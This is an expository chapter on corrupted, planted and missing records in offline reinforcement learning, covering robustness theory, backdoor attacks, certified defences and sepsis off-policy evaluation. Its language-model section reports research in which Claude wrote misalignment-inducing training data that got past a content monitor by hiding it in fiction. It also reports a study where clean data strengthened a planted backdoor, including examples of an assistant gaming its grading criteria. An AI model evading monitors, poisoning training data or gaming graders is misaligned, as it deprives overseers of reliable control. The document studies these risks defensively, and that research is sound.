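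The last row of the table includes emergency braking at 8 metres. Full braking reduces the impact speed from 10 to 4.5 m/s, but this does not affect $h$, which is 25 for a crash at any speed. Braking gets the better value, about 22.0 compared with 23.0, only because it delays the crash by a few tenths of a second. If the severity of a violation matters, $h$ has to be defined so that it depends on severity.

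Like TD3+BC, FOCAL moves the imitated action along the gradient of the value function instead of weighting logged actions exponentially. When it runs, it generates several candidate actions (16 in one set of experiments), discards those with a positive $Q_h$ and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated return. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest $Q_h$. Near the boundary, it draws candidates from a narrower range.

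Keswani and colleagues compared FOCAL with seven other methods on 26 DSRL tasks, using logs that mixed safe and unsafe behaviour. FOCAL and FISOR were the only methods whose average cost was within the limit on every task. On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, FOCAL had a higher average return than FISOR (0.47 versus 0.33) at the same average cost. On nine driving tasks, their returns were almost equal, but FOCAL's cost was 0.70 and FISOR's was 0.25. FOCAL was also much faster, taking 1.43 seconds to run a thousand steps of the Walker task, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

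Some policies exceeded the cost limit even when the average did not. On the harder of the car's two goal tasks, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 over three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if at least one of the three policies exceeded the limit. This matters because a hospital, for example, would deploy only one policy.

### What a crash record is worth

A single score can't capture the value of a crash record, because a record that is worthless to imitate can still help a method learn where danger begins. How useful it is to FISOR or FOCAL depends on the other records. Suppose the log contains three vehicles that approached the wall at 10 m/s. Two began braking at 15 and 12 metres and stopped in time, while the third began braking at 8 metres and crashed. These records place the boundary between safe and unsafe braking distances somewhere between 8 and 12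 metres. Another crash after braking at 3 metres would not narrow that range, but a crash after braking at 9.5 metres would narrow it to between 9.5 and 12 metres. A near miss is just as informative, because it lowers the upper limit. A vehicle that brakes at 10.5 metres and stops half a metre from the wall shows that 10.5 metres is enough.

A hospital's log may already contain a substitute for such records. When a technician grabs the joystick to prevent a collision, the log can record the reason for the takeover. Marking the last state before the takeover as a violation lets the value function learn that earlier states leading to it are also risky. Some of those trips would have ended well without help, so the estimate will be conservative, as it is with PROCO's margin. If the hospital instead cuts the recording at the takeover without noting why, the most informative moment of the trip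 looks like ordinary safe driving.

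## Wrong, corrupted and planted records

Logs also contain steps that did not happen as recorded, unlike a recording that is accurate but stops at a takeover. Any part of a transition can be wrong. The state is wrong if a dirty sensor reports an empty corridor while someone is standing there. The action is wrong if the log stores the speed the software requested even though the wheels slipped. The reward is wrong if the robot gets credit for a delivery to the wrong ward, and the next state is wrong if a network delay causes the log to store a reading from three seconds later.

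Most errors in training records are accidents, unrelated to what a policy might learn from them. Someone who plants false records chooses them for their effect on the policy, so a small number can do far more harm than the same number of accidental errors.

### What no algorithm can avoid

How much harm the worst choice of false records can do is the subject of *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021). In their model, an adversary inspects a clean log of $N$ transitions and replaces up to $\epsilon N$ of them with anything at all. The learner sees only the result. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably keep its loss, on every problem, below the order of

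$$d\,H\,\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ is the dimension of the problem. For a table with a separate entry for each state and action, $d$ is the number of entries. The result holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner could decide in advance how often to log each action.

The proof uses the rarest of the $d$ entries, which accounts for at most $1/d$ of the log. An adversary who changes only that entry's records can raise its average reward by $d\epsilon$. Suppose the average reward of another action lies halfway between the true and the false average. The log is the same whether the rare action is really better or only looks better, so in one of the two cases the learner loses $d\epsilon/2$ at every step. With 1,000 equally common entries, rewards between 0 and 1, and one false record in 10,000, the loss is 0.05 per step.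 With one false record in 1,000, the adversary can replace every record of one entry.

In the hospital's log of 1.75 million transitions, one in 1,000 is 1,750 records. If the robot braked hard near a person for only 1,750 seconds in the year, that many false records could change everything it learns about braking hard near people.

Ordinary supervised learning suffers less from this problem because it has methods whose error from corrupted data does not grow with the dimension. A learner that fills in a table has to estimate a separate average for each entry, and an adversary can target the weakest one. Accidental errors are usually spread across the entries. If one reward in 1,000 is wrong at random, each average shifts by at most about a thousandth of the reward range. But accidental errors can also be concentrated. For example, a sensor cable that comes loose only under hard braking falsifies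 the records of hard braking, which are the ones the robot needs most.

Collecting more data does not remove this loss. When the log covers every state and action well, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has a sampling error that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, plus a term proportional to $\epsilon$ that does not shrink as the log grows. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory beyond tables and linear models. In the linear case, corruption adds a loss of order $\zeta d/n$, where $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption and $n$ is the number of episodes. This matches the known lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

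### Not knowing how much of the log is wrong

Ye and colleagues' algorithm requires the value of $\zeta$, and Zhang and colleagues' algorithm requires the value of $\epsilon$ when coverage is incomplete, because the pessimistic penalty must account for false records as well as sparse data. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement.

Their argument uses two actions, illustrated here by a delivery robot choosing between two lifts. Suppose its log contains 1,000 trips. The robot took the service lift on 100 of them and arrived on time 60 times. It took the main lift on the other 900 and arrived on time 450 times. If the log is clean, the service lift is better, at 60% against 50%. But someone may have changed 20 of the service lift's late arrivals to on-time ones, which would make its real rate 40%. The log looks identical in both cases. An algorithm that finds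 the best action in every clean log must therefore choose the service lift, and if the records are false, only 40% of its deliveries will be on time, instead of 50% with the main lift.

If the hospital knows that at most 2% of the trips are false, it can assume the worst for each lift. Removing 20 punctual arrivals leaves 40% for the service lift and 47.8% for the main lift, so the robot takes the main lift. If the log was accurate, this caution lowers the rate of punctual arrivals by ten percentage points. A robot that learns online can check by taking the service lift another hundred times, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider robust offline learning strictly harder than robust online learning.

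### Which errors do most harm in practice

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested which kind of error most damages the algorithms people use, a question that worst-case theory does not answer. Yang and colleagues took D4RL's medium-replay logs for three simulated robots and added random noise to one part of 30% of the transitions. They then trained policies on the damaged logs and ran them in the undamaged simulator. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the three robots. EDAC is a pessimistic algorithm that trains many value networks and uses their lowest estimate, and Robust IQL is Yang and colleagues' own method.

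| Damaged part | Cloning | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |

Wrong next states did the most harm to EDAC, CQL and IQL. Averaged over the four kinds of damage, EDAC lost 68.5% of the performance it had when trained on the clean logs, CQL lost 42.3% and IQL lost 31.2%. Cloning lost only 0.4%, but this overstates its robustness. It uses neither rewards nor next states, so two of the four tests could not have affected it, and its scores were low to begin with.

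Value-based methods are so sensitive to errors in the next state because they learn from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. A wrong reward changes the target by only one step's reward, and some pessimistic algorithms can do well even when every reward is wrong. A wrong next state changes $V(s')$, the estimate of all the reward still to come. The noise may also produce a state that no robot has ever been in, and the network's estimate for that state could be almost anything. Yang and colleagues found that wrong next states gave the targets a heavy tail, with a few extremely far from the rest, whereas wrong rewards hardly changed the targets' distribution.

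A few extreme targets matter because the usual squared loss gives large errors disproportionate weight. Suppose 99 records of an action have a target of 50 and one false record has a target of −4,950. The estimate that minimises the squared loss is the mean, which is 0. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states.

Yang and colleagues also tested errors chosen to do harm, in the same share of transitions. IQL's average score over all four kinds of error fell from 43.6 with random errors to 33.1 with harmful ones. Scores fell most when actions were corrupted, from 63.3 to 31.0 for IQL and from 25.7 to 11.6 for cloning. The harmful reward errors reversed the reward's sign, and IQL scored 57.8, close to its 59.1 with random noise.

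### Robust IQL and its blind spot

Robust IQL makes three changes to IQL. It rescales the state variables so that those with large numbers do not dominate. It also replaces the squared loss for the action values with the Huber loss,

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le \delta, \\ |x| - \delta/2 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the difference between target and estimate. Beyond the threshold $\delta$, a larger error no longer pulls harder. With $\delta = 10$, the estimate in the example above is 49.9 instead of 0.

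The third change in Robust IQL is to train more value networks and use a low quantile of their estimates. IQL normally trains two and uses the lower estimate. Networks tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so this reduces those records' influence on the policy. But when the next states are wrong, repeatedly taking the minimum drives the estimates down without limit. Using a quantile instead lets the user set the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

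With these changes, the average score rose from 43.6 to 60.0 under random errors and from 33.1 to 56.2 under harmful ones. When Yang and colleagues damaged all four parts of the log at once, the Huber loss contributed most. EDAC did better than Robust IQL with randomly wrong actions, and on the Hopper with harmfully chosen states, CQL scored 78.0 and Robust IQL 50.8.

Yang and colleagues also prove that corruption adds at most a term proportional to $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$ to IQL's loss. This term vanishes only if the total corruption $\zeta$ grows more slowly than the number of records $N$. A sensor that fails one day in fifty falsifies the same share of a hospital's records however many it collects, so the proof does not remove the limit that Zhang and colleagues found.

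These tests measured return, and the same repair could make a cost estimate less safe. Suppose one in 100 fast trips past a doorway ends in a collision with a cost of 100, and the others cost nothing. The average cost is 1, which is what the squared loss gives. The Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ gives about 0.01, because it limits the influence of the real collision just as it would limit that of a false record. Robust methods give less weight to rare, extreme records, which may be the ones that matter most in a safety log.

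### Planted records that stay hidden in normal use

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10% of the log in each of four tasks, three in robot control and one in driving, to plant backdoors in policies trained with nine offline reinforcement learning algorithms. None of the algorithms was immune. Without the trigger, the policies performed only 3.4% worse on average. With the trigger present for 5% of an episode, their performance fell by between 47.4% and 64.7%, depending on the task.

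A hospital that tested such a policy would see nothing unusual. Most of the valuation methods described so far would have the same difficulty, because they value a record by its effect on performance under the tested conditions. For example, if the trigger never appears in CUPID's rollouts, there are no failures to trace back to the planted records.

Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoors. With the trigger present, performance improved by 8.1% in one task and by less than 4% in two others, and got slightly worse in the fourth. Gong and colleagues also tried two published methods for detecting planted records. The methods' average F1 scores on the four tasks were 0.12, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect. When a tenth of the records are planted, flagging every record gives an F1 score of 0.18, so the detectors did worse than that on two of the tasks.

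### Certified defences

Because detection is unreliable, some researchers try to guarantee that a limited number of planted records cannot change the policy's behaviour much. *COPA* (2022) introduced the first such framework for offline reinforcement learning. It trains separate policies on separate parts of the log and offers three rules for combining their decisions. For each rule, it certifies the stability of the action chosen in a given state and a lower bound on the total reward.

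Voting among policies can limit the effect of planted trajectories. Suppose 50 policies each learn from a separate share of the trajectories, and in some state 35 of them vote to brake and 15 to drive on. Each trajectory affects only one policy, so nine planted trajectories can change at most nine votes. Even if all nine switched from braking to driving on, braking would still win by 26 votes to 24.

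A guarantee also depends on what the adversary can change. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes interference during data collection, which can alter every later step of a trajectory, from later edits to the log, which affect only the edited transitions. The first calls for a limit on the number of false trajectories, and the second for a limit on the number of false transitions. The paper's defence builds on differential privacy, which restricts how much any single record can affect the result of training.

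A stable action can still be unsafe, because the certificate would hold equally well if 35 policies had voted to drive on. Voting can also suppress true warnings. If only three of the 50 parts of the log contain a near-collision at the swing door, the other 47 policies can outvote the three that learned to slow down there.

### Finding wrong labels with influence functions

Valuation is more successful at finding ordinary labelling errors, as DVRL was with randomised class labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses valuation in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. A wrong preference label therefore has roughly the same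 effect as a wrong reward in a log.

Min and colleagues reversed some of the labels on 15,000 comparisons to imitate two common human biases. They reversed 6.56% of the labels (about 980) to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% (about 630) to favour flattering answers in the other. They then estimated how much each comparison raised the reward model's loss on a small, trusted validation set, and flagged the comparisons with the highest estimates. This method identified the reversed labels better than several outlier detectors and the language model GPT-4o did.

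They also applied the method to the original dataset, without reversing any labels. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. The score is therefore useful for choosing which labels a person should recheck, but deleting all 100 would have removed slightly more correct labels than wrong ones.

The validation set determines which errors the method can find. Min and colleagues knew which errors they were looking for, so they could detect the preference for length with 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was helpful and short, and flattery with 171 in which it was helpful and objective. The hospital could search for the near-collisions that its sensor missed in March if it had a few hundred steps near people, labeled with correct costs. A backdoor is harder to find, because the hospital would need validation examples that contain a trigger it doesn't know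 about.

### Language models and training data that passes inspection

Much of the recent evidence on screening data item by item comes from language models. Fine-tuning such a model on example answers is behaviour cloning, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and each example answer is a demonstration. But a pretrained language model generalises much more broadly than a small robot policy, so a few thousand answers on one subject can change its behaviour on others.

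Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether data meant to misalign a small research model could get past a monitor that screens for harmful content. Working at Anthropic, they had a Claude model write the examples and practise against the monitor, which resembled those the company uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

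Each dataset had up to 5,000 examples and failed the screening if the monitor flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total, according to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026). In the most common type of dataset, the assistant responded correctly to each request, and the harmful pattern appeared only over thousands of examples.

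The test was deliberately one-sided. Claude had full access to the monitor and did not have to make the data resemble real training data. The monitor is also only one of several defences. The result shows that such data exists, but not that anyone is likely to slip it into a real training run, where it might be only a small part of the data.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a small amount of bad data had more effect when good data was added to it. In the main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy of the same model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other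 users without the instruction, the newly trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

Lists of numbers can transmit a language because a model that starts from the same parameters as its teacher can pick up faint statistical patterns in the teacher's output. Anthropic researchers had suggested in 2025 that filtering may be unable to prevent this, even in principle. But Clarke and colleagues saw the same strengthening in three experiments that do not depend on a shared teacher.

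| Behaviour in the presence of the trigger | Planted data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to safety. Its planted examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under an instruction that told it to. Under that same instruction, the model trained on 20% planted and 80% clean examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more than twice as often as the model trained only on planted examples. Under an ordinary instruction, the mixed-data model's rate was 4.5%, close to the untrained model's 4.3%, so a standard test would have missed the change. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, which makes the effect look somewhat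 larger.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the planted data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the data does not reveal which of them goes with German. The task makes up much more of each example than the name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller adjustment, which training favours. In a normal conversation there is no list to continue, and the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves only the name to explain the difference. The share of the behaviour that transfers to conversations with the trigger is

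$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, $q$ is their similarity from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ measure the resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 planted examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76.

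The control experiments fit this explanation. Training on the planted lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using twenty times as many planted lists produced at most 4%. Either removing the names or replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. The formula does not explain everything, because another model learned the behaviour from about 50,000 planted lists alone. The experiments also used small models and purpose-built data, and earlier studies had found that clean data weakens the effect of planted data or makes no difference.

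### What a score for each item misses

A score that depends only on the item itself cannot capture an effect like this, because the same 5,000 lists are harmless in one training set and harmful in another. A linear datamodel also fails, because it adds up separate scores. If neither the planted lists nor the clean lists produce German on their own, it must predict that the two together produce none.

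Shapley values take combinations into account, but they divide a joint effect among the records that produce it. If the planted lists are one player, the clean lists are another, and the utility is minus the rate of German answers, then either group alone has a utility of 0 and both together have −0.72, so each group gets a value of −0.36. The clean lists seem as harmful as the planted ones, although nothing is wrong with them, and deleting either group would remove the backdoor.

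If 5,000 examples in one of the datasets that Claude wrote contribute equally to a harmful change, each accounts for 0.02% of it, which is far too little for a threshold on single examples to catch. Adding up the influence of the whole dataset might reveal the change, but only if the validation set includes the harmful behaviour.

It is therefore safer to test the policy trained on the whole mixture, under every condition that distinguishes one source from another. If the hospital buys a log from another hospital, a policy trained on either log alone may behave well, but this does not show how a policy trained on both will behave. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing data, but they have not yet tested this. For the delivery robot, this could mean leaving its serial number out of the state, if the robots are similar enough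 for the policy to work without it.

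## Estimating safety from the log itself: the case of sepsis treatment

A hospital can't test a treatment policy directly without using it on patients, but it can use off-policy evaluation to assess the policy from records of what doctors did. Several research groups have tried this for sepsis, an infection so severe that organs start to fail. Many sepsis patients have dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). The right doses are uncertain, and too much of either treatment does harm.

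### Reweighting the doctors' patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients who received the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain it with sepsis as their example. Let $\pi_b$ be the doctors' behaviour policy, $\pi_e$ the new policy and $R_n$ the return of patient $n$. The patient's weight and the estimated value of the new policy are

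$$w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n.$$

If the new policy would choose a course of treatment twice as often as the doctors did, each patient who received it counts twice.

The product makes the estimate unreliable when there are many decisions. Suppose doctors choose evenly between two treatments at each of 20 decisions, and the new policy always picks one particular treatment in each state. On average, the policy matches all 20 of the doctors' choices for one patient in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. A matching patient has a weight of 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of zero. In a log of 17,083 patients, there is a 98.4% chance that nobody matches and the estimate is zero. If one patient matches and survives, and survival counts as 1, the estimated survival rate is about 6,100%. The estimates are correct on average over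 many logs, but this doesn't make the hospital's estimate reliable, because it has only one log.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$ keeps the estimated survival rate between 0% and 100% but introduces some bias. With only one matching patient, the estimate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient survived.

The effective sample size shows how much of the log the estimate uses. Gottesman and colleagues calculate it by counting the patients whose weight is not zero. For a policy learned from sepsis records, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test set counted. These 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

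Statisticians often use another formula, $(\sum w_n)^2/\sum w_n^2$, which also accounts for unequal weights. Four patients with equal weights count as four, but four with weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 count as 1.06.

Other methods avoid the product by learning a value function or a simulator from the log. These methods have their own settings, such as the network's size and learning rate, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, raise the question of how to tune them. The methods can also greatly overestimate a policy's value. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, a learned model valued the new policy at about 70, although preventing every death would have been worth only about 50 for stays of average length.

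### Dangers that the log doesn't contain

Evaluation can miss a danger entirely when the log has a gap in coverage. Suppose a log contains 900 mild cases and 100 severe ones, and that half of the mild patients and all of the severe patients received a drug. The new policy never gives the drug, so only the 450 untreated mild patients match it, each with a weight of 2. If nine of them died, the weighted estimate of mortality is 2%, but the policy's true mortality is 11.8% if every severe patient would die without the drug.

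The one warning sign is that the weights average 0.9 over the whole log instead of about 1, because a tenth of the patients have no untreated counterpart. This is easy to miss because, with an effective sample of 25, the average weight varies so much by chance.

The same gap also caused errors in training. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. Because the log had no untreated patients of this kind, the algorithm inferred that minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, might be better. Testing the policy on the same log can't expose this mistake, because the log lacks the patients needed for the test.

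A log can also leave out information the doctors had. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which electronic records miss. An AI system might therefore advise giving a patient more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

An unrecorded variable can greatly distort an estimate. Suppose severe and mild cases are equally common, but the log does not record severity. Treatment reduces mortality from 80% to 50% in severe cases and from 8% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. In the log, 45.5% of treated patients die, compared with 15.2% of untreated ones, so treating no one looks about three times as safe as treating everyone. In fact, mortality would be 44% if no one were treated and 27.5% if everyone were. Checking the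 effective sample size would not reveal the error, because the effective sample is half of the log.

Rare harms are the hardest to estimate, even without these problems. If a policy gravely harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 97.5% chance that 25 matching patients include no such case. If they include one and all 25 are weighted equally, the estimated rate is 4%, forty times too high. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 matching patients without any such case. At 25 matches per 3,855 patients, the log would need to contain about 460,000 patients.

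### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a treatment policy developed on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states. Five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressors made 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. As a precaution, they allowed only treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.

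The researchers built 500 versions of the sepsis treatment policy from different random selections of the data. They estimated each version's value on the remaining records with weighted importance sampling, then kept the version whose estimate had the highest lower confidence bound. On 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, this version had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

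To avoid discarding nearly every patient, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. No weight is then zero, but a single treatment decision that differs from the recommendation still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, other things being equal. Counting the non-zero weights therefore overstates how much of the log the evaluation effectively used.

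Choosing the best of 500 versions, like choosing the best checkpoint, favours those that scored well by chance. Testing the chosen version on a log from other hospitals guards against this, but not against a bias that both logs share.

### The dispute over the estimates

In most of the 500 versions in the original paper, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. This looked suspicious, and Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the evaluation was at fault. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the estimated value of the doctors' treatment, but it hardly affects the AI Clinician's estimate if the AI Clinician would have chosen a different treatment.

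Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the value of the no-drug policy is meaningless because it comes only from the healthiest patients. They noted that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do, so the same bias cannot explain its score. This answers the criticism that the AI Clinician learned to do nothing, but leaves open how far its estimated value depends on the few patients who happened to receive the treatments it recommends.

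Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weak evidence against the original, because Jeter and colleagues used hourly steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues also call the example cherry-picked.

Their objection to the four-hour steps is stronger. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover because a doctor gave vasopressors. The summary of that step may show normal pressure together with vasopressors, and a policy could learn from it to give the drug to patients who don't need it. The transition is misleading even though every measurement is correct. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

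As further evidence, the original paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that such a pattern can be poor evidence that a policy is good. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. All three plots had the same U shape, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so low doses are associated with survival whatever the policy recommends. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both this warning and the AI Clinician paper.

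Arbitrary choices in preparing the log also affect the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting algorithm. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments.

### Six records behind a treatment

The clearest example of a bad recommendation based on little data comes from a replication that used the AI Clinician's published code. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) looked for states in which the policy recommended something doctors rarely did. One such state, in which most measurements were close to normal, occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressors, which they did 161 times. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid together with vasopressors, which doctors had chosen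 only six times.

Ji and colleagues then read the notes of a patient who had been in this state. She was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were removing excess fluid. The recommended treatment would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. In simulations with the learned model, she usually left intensive care while still on vasopressors, sometimes within four hours, something doctors would not allow.

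The way recordings end may explain this expectation. The log covers at most 20 steps, and the last one leads directly to the 90-day outcome. A patient who was still on vasopressors when the recording stopped and later recovered therefore appears to go straight from the drug to survival.

The original paper's precautions did not catch the problem because six records are just above the paper's minimum of five. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states, nearly a third, where doctors had chosen it less often.

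### Finding the records that an estimate depends on

Experts can't read every record, but they can read the few that matter most to an estimate. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much the estimated value $\hat v$ would change if transition $j$ were missing, relative to its size:

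$$\tilde I_j = \frac{|\hat v_{-j} - \hat v|}{|\hat v|}.$$

This is a leave-one-out value, with the estimate as the utility. For some kinds of estimate, Gottesman and colleagues can compute it exactly without repeating the evaluation. One such estimate assigns each state and action the average value of similar logged transitions. Suppose four similar transitions each have a value of 50 and a fifth has −100. The average is 20, and removing the fifth raises it to 50. With 49 good transitions instead of four, removing the bad one raises the average by only 3. A transition therefore has the most influence when the log contains few similar ones, provided that its result is unusual and the policy would choose its action.

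The method handles the results in three ways:

1. If no transition changes the estimate by more than a set share, such as 5%, the estimate appears stable.
2. If some do, an expert judges whether they are typical. If they are not, one can correct or remove them, or reject the estimate.
3. If an influential transition leads to a state where the log contains nothing like the policy's next action, the log can't be used to evaluate the policy, and no expert is needed.

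Gottesman and colleagues tried this on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, a different group from the sepsis patients. The method flagged six of 6,863 transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody treated. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a harmless dip. Another showed late treatment, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. Once these two records were corrected, the method no longer flagged them.

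Influence analysis can't flag patients who are missing from the log, such as untreated severe cases. Like other methods that score records individually, it is also likely to miss an error shared by many records, such as a faulty cuff that reads every patient's blood pressure ten points too high.

### Lower bounds and their cost

Instead of trusting a single estimate, a hospital could require a high-confidence lower bound that exceeds the doctors' performance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a simple version. With probability $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ independent values that span a range $b$ lies within

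$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true mean. In the example with two treatments and 20 decisions, the weighted returns range from 0 to 1,048,576. For 17,083 patients and 95% confidence, the estimated survival rate is then accurate to within about 10,900, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a better bound in 2015, which *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) restates. Their method caps each weighted return at a chosen limit before averaging. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. With a cap of 10, the margin in the simple formula shrinks to 0.10. But the capped average in this example is almost zero, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

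The bound is informative when the new policy stays close to the doctors' own. If the doctors choose the new policy's recommended action 95% of the time, about half of all patients receive that action at all 13 decisions. Each of these patients has a weight of 1.95, and the margin is only 0.02.

Between these cases, the amount of data needed can be impractically large. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that Thomas and colleagues' bound stayed close to zero at every sample size tested, and notes that a tight bound may require ten million trajectories.

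Because strict bounds are pessimistic, researchers usually settle for approximate ones. Komorowski and colleagues used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws patients from the log at random and recalculates the estimate. This shows how much the estimate varies with the choice of patients, but a harm that no matching patient suffered will not appear in any draw.

### Falling back on the doctors

Another safeguard limits the policy itself. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which improves on the behaviour policy only where the log contains enough data. For any action with fewer than a set number of records in a state, SPIBB keeps the behaviour policy's probability. It gives the state's remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

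In the state that Ji and colleagues examined, doctors chose the aggressive treatment in six of 632 records. With a threshold of ten, which *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used in its experiments, SPIBB would recommend it just under 1% of the time, as the doctors did, instead of every time. The policy would also be easier to evaluate because it would match more of the doctors' decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, likewise conclude that learning from such records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

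A high threshold makes the policy copy more and improve less, while a low one lets it rely on too little data. With a suitable threshold, the policy is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. The guarantee covers only average return, so it doesn't protect against dangers that the reward leaves out or bad habits that the doctors already have.

### Testing for specific hazards

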